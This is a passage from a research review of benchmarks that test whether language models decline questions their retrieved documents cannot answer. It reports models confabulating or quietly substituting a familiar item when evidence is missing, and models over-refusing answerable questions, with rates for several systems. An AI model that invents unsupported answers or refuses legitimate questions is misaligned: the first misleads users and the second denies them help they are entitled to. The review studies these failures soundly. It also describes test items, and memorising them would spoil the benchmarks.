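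The levers produce six defects, one of which is missing information. The others are ambiguity, contradiction, false premises, the wrong level of detail (a question about a city's average income when the passage gives two people's salaries) and requests for an opinion that facts can't settle. Each defect comes in three strengths. A competent reader can still answer the items at the lowest strength, so these items identify models that decline too readily.

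Four language models wrote the damaged versions, and all four checked every version. Only items with unanimous approval went into the test. This strictness was justified, because in the set with several documents per question, Nova Pro approved 99% of its own versions, while Claude 4 Sonnet approved 38% of the same ones. An expert then reviewed 180 items from each of the two finished sets and passed 93.1% and 88.3%, respectively. The models had little trouble inserting a contradiction, but their attempts to remove information or create an ambiguity failed the checks far more often, which suggests that it is hard to remove information completely.

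The East India item is a little shaky because gaining a foothold is not the same as taking control, so a careful reader might also decline to answer the undamaged question. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that manufactured defects may not resemble the messier ones in real documents, and that the checks would miss any problem that all four models overlook. They also leave out the search step, so the results cover only how a model uses the passages it gets. Altering a passage also doesn't change a model's weights, and the models may remember many of the answers without the original passage, since the single-document set grew out of 100 questions that every leading model in the study had answered correctly with it.

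An organization that wants to test a chatbot on its own documents can use a simpler kind of damage. Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025), in *Know Or Not*, describe a program, developed partly at the Singapore government's technology agency, that needs no hand-written questions. A language model splits the documents into single facts $F_1, F_2, \dots$ and writes one question $Q_i$ with its answer $A_i$ for each. Filters then discard pairs that resemble each other in keywords or meaning. The aim is that each answer follows from its own fact and from no other:

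$$P(A_i \mid F_i) \approx 1, \qquad P(A_i \mid F_j) \approx 0 \ \text{ for every } j \neq i$$

To test a question, the program removes that question and its answer from the collection and gives the model either all the remaining pairs or the five most similar ones. Foo and colleagues conclude that the probability of a correct answer is then close to zero, so the model should abstain.

The filters can't guarantee that the answer is absent, because they compare pairs one at a time, and two facts together can imply an answer that neither implies alone. Visa rules, one of the benchmark's four areas of Singapore policy, constantly refer to each other. A worse problem is that the model may have learned the answer in training. In a sample item about space flight, the question is which Apollo mission lasted longest, at 12 days, 13 hours and 51 minutes. The program had removed the entry with the answer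 and supplied others about Apollo 11, the Space Shuttle and the Viking 1 lander, but the model still correctly answered "Apollo 17" from memory. The same thing happened with the policy questions, though less often. When GPT-4o got no documents, it attempted nearly every question, and 24% of its answers were at least partly correct. The method works well for checking whether a chatbot sticks to its documents, but it can't establish that the chatbot lacks the answer.

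Puzzles in unfamiliar languages ought to avoid the problem of memory. In the Rosetta Stone puzzles of the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, a school competition, contestants get a list of sentences in a language they have never seen, with English translations, and have to work out the rules and translate new sentences. Everything they need is in the list. Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, took 53 of these puzzles and deleted one example from each. To choose it, they computed a Question Damage Score for every example $j$. If $E_j$ is the set of words in the example, and $W_q$ the set of words in a question $q$ and its official answer, the score is

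$$D_Q(j) = \big|\{\, q : \text{some word in } W_q \cap E_j \text{ occurs in no other example} \,\}\big|.$$

Each example's score is the number of questions that depend on a word found only in that example. In a puzzle on Pali, an ancient Indian language, the word *hoti* ("is") appears only in the third example, and two questions need it. Deleting that example should make both questions unanswerable and leave the rest of the puzzle intact. In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one example scores above zero. The other seven contain enough repetition that they can still be solved after any single example is deleted.

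The score counts anything between two spaces as a word, so it doesn't account for solvers rebuilding a missing word from parts that appear elsewhere. Majmudar and Filatova therefore showed three models each original puzzle with its answers, and asked whether those answers still followed from the shortened version. Of the 46 puzzles that should have become unsolvable, Gemini 3 Flash classified 13 as still solvable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 18 and GPT-5.4 classified 23. Human experts can't easily check these judgments, because the puzzles cover 52 languages and someone who knows one of them can't set that knowledge aside to judge what the examples alone show.

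Models may also be recalling solutions here, because the competition publishes its puzzles and their solutions. On 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash scored at least as high on a shortened version that it had itself judged unsolvable as on the original. On a Cherokee puzzle, its score rose from 0.70 to 0.90 after the deletion. Recall could explain these results, but so could chance, since each model tried each version only once and a deletion usually affects only some of a puzzle's questions. In 14 of the 21 cases the scores were equal, which would also happen if the model had already got the affected questions wrong on the original.

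### Facts newer than the documents and the model

If a fact arose after the model was trained and the documents were last updated, neither can contain it. Several tests use this idea, and Thakur and colleagues apply it to both sources at once in their Minecraft benchmark, DeclineCraft. A game suits the purpose because its makers keep adding things whose properties players can't deduce from the older ones. For example, a player who knows the armor values of iron and gold still can't work out copper's.

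The tested systems search the older part of the wiki, frozen at 31 March 2025, which holds 2,642 pages cut into 11,612 passages. The facts for the unanswerable questions come from the newer part, which holds 170 pages created between April 2025 and September 2026, cut into 712 passages. The team kept pages that existed before the cut-off out of the newer part, even if editors had since updated them. They also removed material from the older part that might describe the future, such as sections on upcoming features and pages on proposed creatures.

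Five steps produce each question. For the question about copper horse armor they run as follows.

1. **Scenario.** A generator model, Qwen3.5 122B-A10B, reads three random older passages and describes a player's situation in under 30 words. Here, the player is riding a horse across the plains and about to leap over a fence gate.
2. **Target passage.** The system ranks the newer passages by their similarity to the scenario, drops technical ones and picks at random among the top five that remain. Here it picks one about copper horse armor, whose page dates from 29 July 2025.
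3. **Fact.** The generator compares the target with the three most similar older passages and lists up to six facts that only the target contains. The system picks one at random: this armor provides 4 armor points.
4. **Question.** The generator writes a question with that fact as its answer and adds it to the scenario: "If I equip copper horse armor, how many armor points will it provide?"
5. **Verification.** A separate model, Gemma 4 31B, searches the older pages three times (for the fact, for the question alone and for the question with its scenario) and reads ten passages per search. The question survives only if the passages neither contain or imply the fact nor answer the question.

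Answerable questions go through the same steps, except that the target passage comes from the older pages. The verifier must then confirm that the older pages contain the answer and that the scenario doesn't reveal it.

The leap over the fence gate is deliberately irrelevant to the armor. Such details draw the search toward familiar pages about horses, much as a real user's background story would. For 71.3% of the unanswerable questions, the search returned at least one of the passages the generator had used to write the scenario. When Thakur and colleagues removed the scenarios, ten models correctly abstained on 57.4% of the unanswerable questions, up from 50.9%. A test without scenarios would therefore make models look more cautious than they are.

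Finally, the team read every unanswerable question and replaced 21 malformed ones. One was about an invented "steel and fire striker", and another was about a creeper (a monster without hands) wielding a diamond sword. They also allowed at most two questions per passage and ten per page, so that a few long pages wouldn't dominate. The test has 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions.

Gemma 4 31B is also one of the 27 models tested, which may inflate its score. The unanswerable set excludes any candidate question for which Gemma classified the older passages as containing the answer. When tested on the remaining questions with passages from the same pages, it was likely to classify them as insufficient again. Gemma ranked first on the measure that combines attempts and correct abstentions, and some of its lead could come from this selection.

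### What can invalidate such a test

The most obvious danger is leakage, where the model has learned the supposedly missing facts in training. Published knowledge cut-offs offer some assurance, but 11 of the 27 models came out after March 2025 without one. Thakur and colleagues therefore asked every model the 300 unanswerable questions without any documents and graded the replies against reference answers from the newer pages. GPT-OSS 120B scored highest, at 19.8%. Its knowledge cut-off is June 2024, before any of those pages existed, so its correct answers must be lucky guesses based on how similar things work in the game. No model without a published cut-off scored higher, and the team found no evidence of leakage.

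This rules out a model that had learned all the new pages. It wouldn't detect one that had learned a few of the facts and guessed the rest less successfully than GPT-OSS 120B. The Qwen3.5 models, which scored 8.9%, often answer that the new items don't exist, which is some independent evidence that they were not trained on pages about them. The audit also shows that many of the questions are open to an educated guess. A test built on dates works only until models are trained on the newer pages. A model trained on the current wiki could have learned that copper horse armor provides 4 points, so the team designed the process to be repeated with a later cut-off.

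A question's wording can also reveal whether it is answerable. If unanswerable questions tend to mention a "new" item or a recent update, a model can learn to decline whenever such words appear, regardless of whether it has the answer. Thakur and colleagues discarded every question that contained a word from a long list, including "recently", "added", the names of months and any year from 2000 on. They did not show the generator this list, because in an early trial, giving it the list made its questions stiffer and easier to tell apart. They then trained a simple classifier to guess from the text alone whether a question was answerable. After they removed all words that occur in page titles, the classifier scored 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, so the style reveals very little.

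With those words left in, the classifier reached 0.80. Some of this is unavoidable, because a question about a new item has to name it, and an unfamiliar name gives a model good reason to doubt that it knows the answer. Training a model on questions like these would be a problem, because it could learn to decline when a question contains the word "copper". Muhamed and colleagues see the same risk in any fixed set of questions and propose generating new ones for each round of testing, though they acknowledge that a model could still learn to recognize the typical traces of their levers.

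The answer may also exist outside the sources that were searched. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) examines 800 questions in six languages that are labeled unanswerable in two well-known collections. Some of the factual ones were unanswerable only because the search had missed web articles that contained the answer. The label is fair for a system confined to one document, but it has to change when a wider search makes the question answerable.

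A new page can repeat an old fact, so dates alone don't guarantee that the answer is absent. When Thakur and colleagues tried out their question generator, the verifier they used at that stage rejected 18% of the draft questions from newer pages because the older pages already contained the fact. In the final test, the verifier read at most ten of the 11,612 passages per search, so it could have missed an answer. Searching for the fact itself makes this less likely, because it can find passages that a search using only the question would miss. The team also read through the material themselves and found no unanswerable question with an answer in the older pages. The risk is smallest for a system that searches once and reads five passages, because it will probably miss any answer that the verifier's more thorough search missed. The risk is greater for a system that rewrites its query and searches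 again, because it could find a correct answer and be marked as failing to abstain.

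## How much worse do models do, and what do they say instead?

Asking a model the same questions with and without documents is the cleanest way to measure what it loses without them. On the 700 answerable Minecraft questions, Thakur and colleagues found a mean accuracy of 24.3% from memory and 68.5% with five retrieved passages. They averaged over 40 configurations of 27 models, 13 of which they tested both with and without thinking. Three LLM judges gave each answer 1, 0.5 or 0 points, and declining a question earned 0. The models attempted 90.6% of the questions from memory, so declining explains little of the drop, and most of the lost points were due to wrong answers.

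The drop varies a lot between models. Gemini 3 Flash fell least, from 76.2% with passages to 54.1% without. Qwen3 8B with thinking switched on fell most, from 68.5% to 12.2%. Passages therefore narrow the differences between models. Even Qwen3 4B, a small model, scored higher with passages (60.1%) than Gemini 3 Flash did without them. The exact scores are less certain than the drop, because the strictest judge's average was about 12 points below the most lenient one's. But each judge scored both conditions, so strictness can't produce a 44-point difference.

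The FACTS suite shows a similar pattern for some larger models. These are some of the scores that Cheng and colleagues published in December 2025.

| | Correct from memory | Declined from memory | Correct with search | Declined with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1.4% | 83.8% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 1.9% | 63.9% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 13.3% | 77.7% | 9.1% |
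| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 14.0% | 73.2% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% | 22.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.8% | 14.4% | 67.3% | 20.9% |

Unlike the Minecraft comparison, this one uses different questions with and without search. The closed-book questions cover single facts, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*, and include only those that five open-weight models all got wrong. Most of the search questions require combining several facts, such as the birth years of three boxers from the 1960 Olympics, which must be added up. Cheng and colleagues also dropped every search question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. A model without search would probably do even worse on these than on the closed-book set, so the table may understate how much search helps.

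In the suite's one like-for-like comparison, made before the final filtering, Gemini models of the time answered 30% of the two-step questions correctly without search and 38% with it. The gain is small, but search helps only if the model can find the separate facts and combine them, and those models were older than the ones in the table.

Claude 4.5 Opus declined only 14% of the closed-book questions, so it must have answered about 55% incorrectly. GPT-5 mini answered far fewer questions correctly, but it gave wrong answers to only about 16%.

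### What the user reads instead

One of the unanswerable Minecraft questions asks for the archetypes of the Sulfur Cube, a creature added to the game after the March 2025 cut-off. It has twelve, determined by the block it absorbs. From memory, GPT-OSS 120B listed three, including a charged one "created when a Normal Sulfur Cube is struck by lightning". This confabulation resembles a real mechanic, since lightning does charge creepers, an older monster in the game. With five older wiki passages in its context, the same model abstained. After further searches returned the page on another monster, it replied that "The Magma Cube (sometimes called a 'Sulfur Cube')" comes in three sizes.

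The last reply is a substitution, in which the model replaces the thing in the question with something familiar and answers about that. Substitutions are hard to catch because the facts in them can be correct. For example, Magma Cubes do come in three sizes. After denying that copper horse armor exists, Qwen3 32B added, "If you meant golden horse armor, it provides 7 armor points." That is also true, and here the reply at least made the switch clear.

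A model can also substitute a date. In the Dallas example from Ming and colleagues, the 2015 figures are 12.8% for carpooling and 3.5% for public transport. A model that names carpooling as the larger group in 2009 has used figures from the wrong year. Its answer is probably right, because such a large gap is unlikely to have opened in six years, but the passage doesn't establish it.

A model may also answer correctly from memory or by inference, as with the correct guesses about new Minecraft items. Without documents, GPT-OSS 120B attempted nearly all of the unanswerable questions and earned 20.3% of the available points on its attempts. GPT-5 mini and nano attempted only 57.5% but earned 26.7% of the available points on those attempts, so they seem to have been somewhat able to pick the questions they were more likely to get right.

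Thakur and colleagues' labels give a rough estimate of how common these replies are. Without documents, the models abstained on 17% of the unanswerable questions, denied the premise of 32%, and tried to answer the remaining half or so, getting most of those wrong. With retrieved passages, they denied the premise of 14%. Substitutions have no separate label, so they are counted among both the denials and the attempted answers. The mix also varies by model family. Without documents, nine of the 14 families denied premises more often than they abstained.

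These labels appear fairly reliable. The LLM judge that assigned them agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 96% of a sample of 70 replies. Most disagreements involved replies that first say the context lacks the answer and then deny that the item exists.

### How often models answer without the evidence

In other tests, too, models often answer when their documents don't contain the answer, but the rates differ so widely that the details of each test matter.

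For FaithEval, Ming and colleagues used a language model to rewrite passages from ten older question collections, removing the evidence for the answer. This produced about 2,400 unanswerable questions, and human annotators agreed on them in more than 98% of cases. The models were instructed to use only the context and to reply "unknown" if it lacked the information. All 18 models tested, none newer than September 2024, scored 13.6 to 68.4 percentage points lower on the rewritten passages than on the originals. Phi-3-medium, a 14-billion-parameter model, answered 75.8% of the original questions correctly, close to the best result of 80.1%, but replied "unknown" only 7.4% of the time when the evidence was removed.

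That drop reflects two different skills, finding an answer and noticing that there isn't one, and Phi-3-medium had only the first. Accepting other phrases for "unknown" changed the scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by less than one point, so the required wording did not hold the stronger models back.

Models are worse at noticing a gap when they are given more documents. In RefusalBench, Muhamed and colleagues gave models questions with passages, many of which had a defect, and told them either to answer or to choose a code for the reason they couldn't. More than 30 models took the version with one passage per question, and nine of the stronger ones also took a version with several documents. On the questions that called for a refusal, the best score was 73.0% with one passage (Claude 4 Sonnet) and 47.4% with several documents (DeepSeek-R1). Claude 4 Sonnet scored 36.1% with several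 documents.

The best model's score of 47.4% may understate how often it refused to answer these questions, because a refusal earns credit only if the model also names the right reason. Models tend to blame missing information whatever the defect is. When a passage gave the wrong level of detail, for example, models given one passage reported missing information 82% of the time. The figures for questions where information really was missing, averaged over the models, are more useful for this topic.

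| What the models did when information was missing | One passage | Several documents |
|---|---|---|
| Declined and gave missing information as the reason | 88.1% | 28.7% |
| Declined for another reason | 0.4% | 14.3% |
| Answered | 11.5% | 56.9% |

The models detected that the answer was missing in almost nine cases out of ten when given a single passage, but answered more than half the time when given several documents. One likely reason is that extra documents supply more material for a plausible answer. Irrelevant passages also distract models, as when one about charging fouls in sport drew attention away from one about credit charges. Some of the answers may also have been justified, because a fact is harder to remove from several documents than from one. But the expert who reviewed samples of both sets rejected too few questions for this to explain much of the 45-point difference.

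Models do similarly poorly on company documents. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has 983 test cases built from 491 queries that real users put to RAG systems in fields such as energy, law and finance. The queries include detailed instructions on matters such as role and format, and many also have rules for handling missing or conflicting evidence. A typical query might request a table of third-quarter revenue by region, with "Data Unavailable" instead of an estimate wherever the data are incomplete. In 227 cases, the documents are on the right topic but lack the necessary evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer 42.7% of these, the best result among 13 models, and Qwen3-30B-Instruct declined 6.6%.

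Explicit rules for handling evidence made little difference to these rates. The instructions included such rules in 157 cases and omitted them in 69, but only two of the 13 models did significantly better with them. The two groups contain different queries, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules. The test may also be too strict for some of its open-ended queries, where a partial answer with a warning would help the user more than a refusal.

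All of these tests keep facts out of the documents. *AbstentionBench* looks at a broader range of unanswerable questions. It combines 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 questions in total, and covers six situations:

- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question rests on a false premise.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
- The answer depends on personal opinion.
- The background information lacks a necessary detail.
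- It is unclear what the user means.

Some questions lack a detail needed to answer them, as when a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but leaves out the dog's weight. The ten models in the main comparison, none newer than GPT-4o and o1, abstained on nearly all questions in the Known Unknowns dataset and on almost none in MediQ, a dataset of medical questions. Presumably the wording of a question that nobody can answer often shows that it is unanswerable, while a medical case with one detail missing looks much like a complete one. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B had the highest averages, but no model was best throughout. Small differences between models mean little because the LLM judge was right on only 88% of a hand-labeled sample.

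### Refusing questions that have an answer

Models can also abstain too often. In the Minecraft test, Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking had the highest correct abstention rate of the 40 configurations, at 87.7%, but it also declined 21.3% of the answerable questions. On average, the configurations declined only 2.7% of the answerable questions when they had retrieved passages. One question Gemini declined asks which creature would make an attacking cave spider run away. The first retrieved passage mentions that cave spiders "are scared of armadillos", but the model replied that the context did not contain the answer.

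The rates in RefusalBench are far higher. When questions had only the slightest defects and were still answerable, the models refused 34% of them with one passage and 46% with several documents. GPT-4o refused more than 60% of them in the one-passage version. It also answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, a rate that would look excellent on its own. Muhamed and colleagues found a strong negative correlation (−0.78) between the two kinds of error, so a model that rarely answers when it should refuse tends to refuse when it should answer. These rates don't carry over to ordinary questions, because RefusalBench alters its questions to look suspicious and requires models to rely on the documents.

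Excessive refusal is easy to miss in a test's headline figures. *AbstentionBench* checks for it by measuring precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were appropriate, and finds that precision is generally high. But precision depends on the mix of questions. If a test has 300 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions, and a model declines 240 of the unanswerable ones and 30 of the answerable ones, its precision is 89% (240 out of 270), even though it refuses 30% of the questions it should answer.

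Trust-Align 3B was trained to decline when the documents don't state the answer. On the Minecraft questions, this training made it decline more often, but not much better at picking out the questions it would get wrong. It declined 395 of the answerable questions, and the model it was built from scored 43.2% on those, not far below that model's overall 49.1%. When Trust-Align did answer, it was right 52.2% of the time, against 50.3% for the original model. Because it declined so many questions, its accuracy on all the answerable ones fell to 22.7%.

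Even a short warning in the prompt can lower accuracy. When Ming and colleagues told models to reply "conflict" if the documents disagreed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on ordinary passages without conflicts fell from 90% to 85%, and GPT-4o's fell from 85% to 83%.

### Correct answers from insufficient context

A model can still answer correctly without sufficient context. Joren and colleagues gave several models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, questions from three collections together with retrieved text. When their automatic rater judged the text insufficient, the leading models still answered 35–62% of the questions correctly, despite instructions to rely only on the search results. Joren and colleagues examined such correct answers and found eight explanations for them.

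| Why the answer can be correct | Example |
|---|---|
| A yes/no guess is right half the time | Is there a total eclipse in the United States this year? |
| There are few options to choose from | Which band has more members, Chvrches or Goodbye Mr. Mackenzie? |
| The context holds fragments, and the model infers the link | The question is about the original voice of the character in the game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The context names Mickey Mouse's voice but doesn't connect the game with Mickey Mouse. |
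| The context holds part of the answer, and memory supplies the rest | The context names the actresses in *Claudine's Return*, and the model remembers their television roles. |
| The answer takes a long chain of steps, and the model completes it | How many cyclists have won all three of the women's equivalents of the Grand Tours in one year? |
| The question is ambiguous, and the model guesses the intended meaning | Who is the spouse of a cast member of *King of the Mountain*? (The film has many cast members.) |
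| The rater or the grader made a mistake | The context was sufficient after all, or the answer was actually wrong. |
| The model already knew the answer | It answers correctly without any documents. |

There are no counts for the categories, so their relative importance is uncertain. Joren and colleagues believe that prior knowledge explains most of the correct answers. They also report that many remain after they exclude the questions that a model could answer without documents. Those answers could still come from memory. Calderon and colleagues showed that models often store facts that they can't recall from a plain question. A passage that mentions the right people or places might be enough for a model to recall such a fact, even if the passage doesn't contain the answer.

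Rater mistakes are unlikely to explain much of the 35% success rate in the insufficient group. Suppose a collection had 300 sufficient contexts and 200 insufficient ones. At the error rate from the hand-labeled set (4 in 62), the rater would wrongly label about 19 of the 300 as insufficient, so roughly a tenth of the insufficient group would not belong there. That is too few to account for the success rate unless the rater makes many more errors on these collections than on the hand-labeled set, which is possible for Musique, with its long chains of facts.

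The category matters more to a system's operator than the total, because a model that answered correctly from memory will usually be right again, but one that guessed between two bands may not be. The proportions will also depend on the subject. Newer models have learned more about films and musicians than those of 2024, so they probably answer more of these questions correctly, but memory helps little with a company's unpublished documents.

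### Questions that the documents answer only in part

Many questions need several facts, and the documents may contain only some of them. A Minecraft player might ask whether copper horse armor would let a horse survive three arrows. Older wiki pages cover arrow damage and horse health, but not the armor's protection. The most helpful reply would explain what the pages support and name the missing fact. Such a reply is hard to score in tests that give one verdict per question. *AbstentionBench* counts a partial answer as an abstention, and Joren and colleagues class any context that covers only part of a question as insufficient.

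*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes a pilot study that scores each part of a question separately. The study has five scenarios, each with a three-part question. In one, an applicant to a master's course asks whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English test score the course requires and whether an average of 70% is high enough. In each case, the model receives one of six versions of the reference material. Three versions cover one part of the question, two cover two parts, and one covers all three. Across the five scenarios, this gives 30 cases, with 50 covered and 40 uncovered parts.

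The incomplete versions are meant to suggest a conclusion that the material doesn't support. In a scenario about the surcharge that migrants to the United Kingdom pay for health care, one incomplete version confirms that the user must pay it and that family members have the same entitlement as the user, but doesn't explain what the payment covers. A model can easily conclude that health care will then be free for the whole family.

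Mohammadi ran Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B five times on every case with a simple prompt that supplied the reference material. He then repeated the test with an added instruction to answer only from the material and to point out anything the material didn't cover. Claude Haiku 4.5 was also the judge.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5, simple prompt | Claude Haiku 4.5, with instruction | Llama 3.1 8B, simple prompt | Llama 3.1 8B, with instruction |
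|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered parts with an unsupported claim | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Covered parts with an unsupported addition | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Covered parts left unanswered | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |

With the simple prompt, both models filled most of the gaps from their own knowledge. The judge marked any claim that went beyond the material, even a true one, so the 71% and 90% figures are not rates of false claims. The simple prompt also didn't tell the models to avoid filling gaps. When the prompt did, Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped filling them and still answered every part that the material covered. Llama 3.1 8B almost stopped too, but it then failed to answer 7% of the covered parts.

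The errors that remained were mostly small exaggerations. The material included the phrase "most programmes require 6.5" in the English test, and a model replied that the score needed is 6.5. In another case, "many job sites prohibit bots" became a flat "No". Such errors can matter a great deal to the user. An applicant whose course requires a 7 would rely on the wrong number, and the rest of the reply would look well supported.

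The strong effect of one instruction seems to contradict Miao and colleagues, who found that rules for handling evidence barely raised the refusal rate. The difference probably comes from the material. Mohammadi's models read a short text, so it was fairly easy to see which parts of the question the text covered. In EnterpriseRAG, models had to search many retrieved documents for evidence that wasn't there, while also following rules about role and format. An instruction can make a model more likely to decline, but the model still has to detect that something is missing.

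The pilot's other findings are less secure, because they depend on the judge. Mohammadi scored the same replies again with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. With the instruction, the share of covered parts scored as having an unsupported addition rose from 2% under the first judge to 17% under the second for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 8% to 19% for Llama 3.1 8B. With the simple prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 handled 54% of all parts correctly and Llama 3.1 8B 44% according to the first judge, but the second judge's scores were 30% and 32%, too close to show which model did better. Under the second judge, the instruction still reduced unsupported claims on uncovered parts, from 85% to 2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 93% to 9% for Llama 3.1 8B.

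Human labels don't settle the matter either. Mohammadi labeled 30 parts by hand without seeing the judges' verdicts, and agreed with the first judge on 20 and the second on 22. When he reread the disagreements, he sided with the judge on some and found others borderline. People can easily tell whether a reply addresses a part of the question, but have much more trouble telling whether it slightly overstates the source.

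The study is a small pilot, and one person wrote the cases, the scoring rules and the hand labels. Both judges come from the same company, and one graded its own replies. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so well with the instruction that stronger models would need harder cases to show any difference. The scoring also lets a model pass on an uncovered part of a question by leaving that part out. The user then gets no false claim, but also no warning that part of the question is unanswered.

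## Does retrieved text make a model more or less willing to admit ignorance?

Comparisons of models with and without documents have produced opposite results for abstention. Joren and colleagues found that documents made models from 2024 abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstentions fell from 84.1% of questions to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Rashtchian and Juan, summarizing the same work, report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. On Thakur and colleagues' Minecraft questions, however, one round of retrieval raised the mean correct abstention rate from 17.1% to 56.4%. The rate rose significantly in 38 of 40 configurations and fell significantly in none.

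An operator would expect document search to make a chatbot guess more often instead of admitting ignorance, based on the 2024 figures, but less often based on the Minecraft figures, which would be one reason to add it.

### What the percentages count

Thakur and colleagues' abstention rate covers only unanswerable questions, so a higher rate is always better. Joren and colleagues' questions all have known answers, which the documents often contain, so a model that abstains less may just be finding the answers there.

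FreshQA, one of Joren and colleagues' three question collections, asks about facts that change over time and supplies web pages chosen to support each answer. The automatic rater judged these pages sufficient for 77.4% of the questions. A perfectly candid model that knew none of the answers would abstain on 100% of the questions without the pages and about 23% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6% when it was given context. Joren and colleagues don't name the collection behind those two figures, but they report the same 100% for FreshQA. If both figures come from FreshQA, the fall is close to what a perfectly candid model would show.

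Claude's figures are harder to interpret. Its published scores imply that, with documents, it correctly answered about 64% of the questions in FreshQA, 55% in Musique and 51% in the Wikipedia-based HotpotQA. That leaves at most 49% for abstentions on any of the three, so the 52% abstention rate is probably not a share of all questions and may cover only those with insufficient context. Gemma's 10.2% is for all questions, while its 66.1% is only for those with insufficient context. Those questions may well be harder, in which case Gemma would have made more mistakes on them anyway.

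The same paper has a cleaner comparison of two small models, which answered the same questions with and without documents under nearly identical prompts.

| | Correct, without → with documents | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Musique | 2.8% → 19.6% | 76.4% → 53.6% | 20.8% → 26.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 18.8% → 36.8% | 57.0% → 40.4% | 24.2% → 22.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Musique | 6.6% → 28.8% | 29.8% → 11.8% | 63.6% → 59.4% |
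| Mistral 7B, HotpotQA | 32.0% → 46.6% | 7.6% → 9.2% | 60.4% → 44.2% |

Abstentions fell in three of the four rows, but so did wrong answers. Wrong answers rose only for Llama on Musique, where correct answers rose by almost three times as much.

These totals still mix sufficient and insufficient contexts. Joren and colleagues separate the two for their 115 hand-labeled cases, 52 of which had insufficient context. Five models abstained on 50% to 73% of those 52, with a mean of 59%, and on only 2% to 11% of the rest. That mean is very close to the 56.4% that Thakur and colleagues measured, with different models and questions, when the documents lacked the answer. The two teams' results differ on how often models abstain with no documents at all, which was 34% to 100% of the time for the three large models in the 2024 study and 17% in the Minecraft test.

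The questions probably explain much of that gap. Joren and colleagues suggest that models often abstained without documents because FreshQA's questions are time-dependent. A model asked about a current fact has an obvious reason to decline. The wording of the Minecraft questions gives no such reason, and models mostly guessed or denied that the item existed. The starting rates also matter, since retrieval could only lower a rate of 100% and had little room to lower one of 17%.

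### Labels, prompts and model generations

If premise denials count as abstentions, the gain in the Minecraft result falls from 39 points to 21. The mean still rises, from 49.5% without documents to 70.2% with them, and the rise remains significant in 32 of the 40 configurations.

A more serious problem is that the prompts may have differed. Joren and colleagues' main prompt for use with documents asked for an accurate, concise answer based only on the search results, ended with "The answer is:", and did not mention "I don't know". The one closed-book prompt they print, for Llama and Mistral, does offer that reply. If the larger models got it too, they lost that explicit option when they received the documents, which could lower abstention by itself.

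Thakur and colleagues' prompts specified a different refusal for each condition. Without documents, the refusal was "I do not know the answer", and with documents, it was "The provided context does not contain the answer". Models may give the second reply more readily because they can compare the question with the supplied text. The wording changed when the documents were added, so the experiment can't separate their effects. However, models didn't simply become more reluctant to answer when given documents. Their mean attempt rate on the answerable questions rose from 90.6% to 97.3%, and both rates improved in 33 configurations.

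The two studies provide little evidence about differences between model generations, since no model appears in both. Thakur and colleagues found no significant link between a model's release date and how often it correctly abstained when given documents, but they did not test whether retrieval affects older and newer models differently.

### More passages and more searches

Comparisons between different amounts of retrieved text are easier to interpret because the prompt for the final answer stays the same. Thakur and colleagues gave eight models between one and ten passages per question. The table shows the means.

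| Passages | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct abstention rate | about 10% | 58.5% | 56.0% | 54.8% | 52.4% | 49.9% |
| Accuracy on answerable questions | about 26% | 54.7% | 64.5% | 68.2% | 70.4% | 72.2% |

A single passage produces the entire gain in abstention, and mean abstention falls each time more passages are added. So the gain seems to come from having some document to check the question against, or from the prompt that accompanies it, and very little from the amount of information. Accuracy, however, rises steeply up to about three passages, because a longer list is more likely to include the right one, and then levels off.

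Letting the model search again reduces abstention further. In the iterative version of the test, the model starts with the same five passages and judges whether they are sufficient. If not, it writes up to five follow-up questions, and the system searches for each and adds the results to the context. This can happen twice. Mean correct abstention fell from 56.4% to 46.4%, with significant falls in 30 of the 40 configurations and no significant rises. OLMo 3 32B fell furthest, from 56.3% to 24.7%. Accuracy on the answerable questions barely changed, from 68.5% to 69.3%. Of the ten points lost, about six became attempted answers and four became premise denials.

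Some of this is the effect of more text. For 11 models that also ran with ten passages from a single search, the mean was 56.8% with five passages, 51.7% with ten and 44.9% with iterative search. Doubling the passages therefore lowered the mean by about five points, out of a total drop of about twelve. The rest could come from the follow-up questions, from a context that grew beyond ten passages, or from the self-assessment. In that step, the model is asked only whether the context is sufficient to answer, and it must write more questions if it decides the context isn't. It is never asked whether the question might have no answer in the collection.

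Better search also makes models more accurate but less likely to abstain. Thakur and colleagues compared six ways of finding five passages, using 12 models. Plain keyword search led to the most abstention, 59.4%, and by my calculation from the per-model scores, the lowest accuracy, about 66%. The default method, which combines keywords with embeddings, led to 54.7% abstention and 70.1% accuracy. With two common refinements, abstention fell to 49.8% and accuracy rose to 71.4%. In one, a language model rewrites the question as several short queries, and in the other, another model re-sorts the results by relevance.

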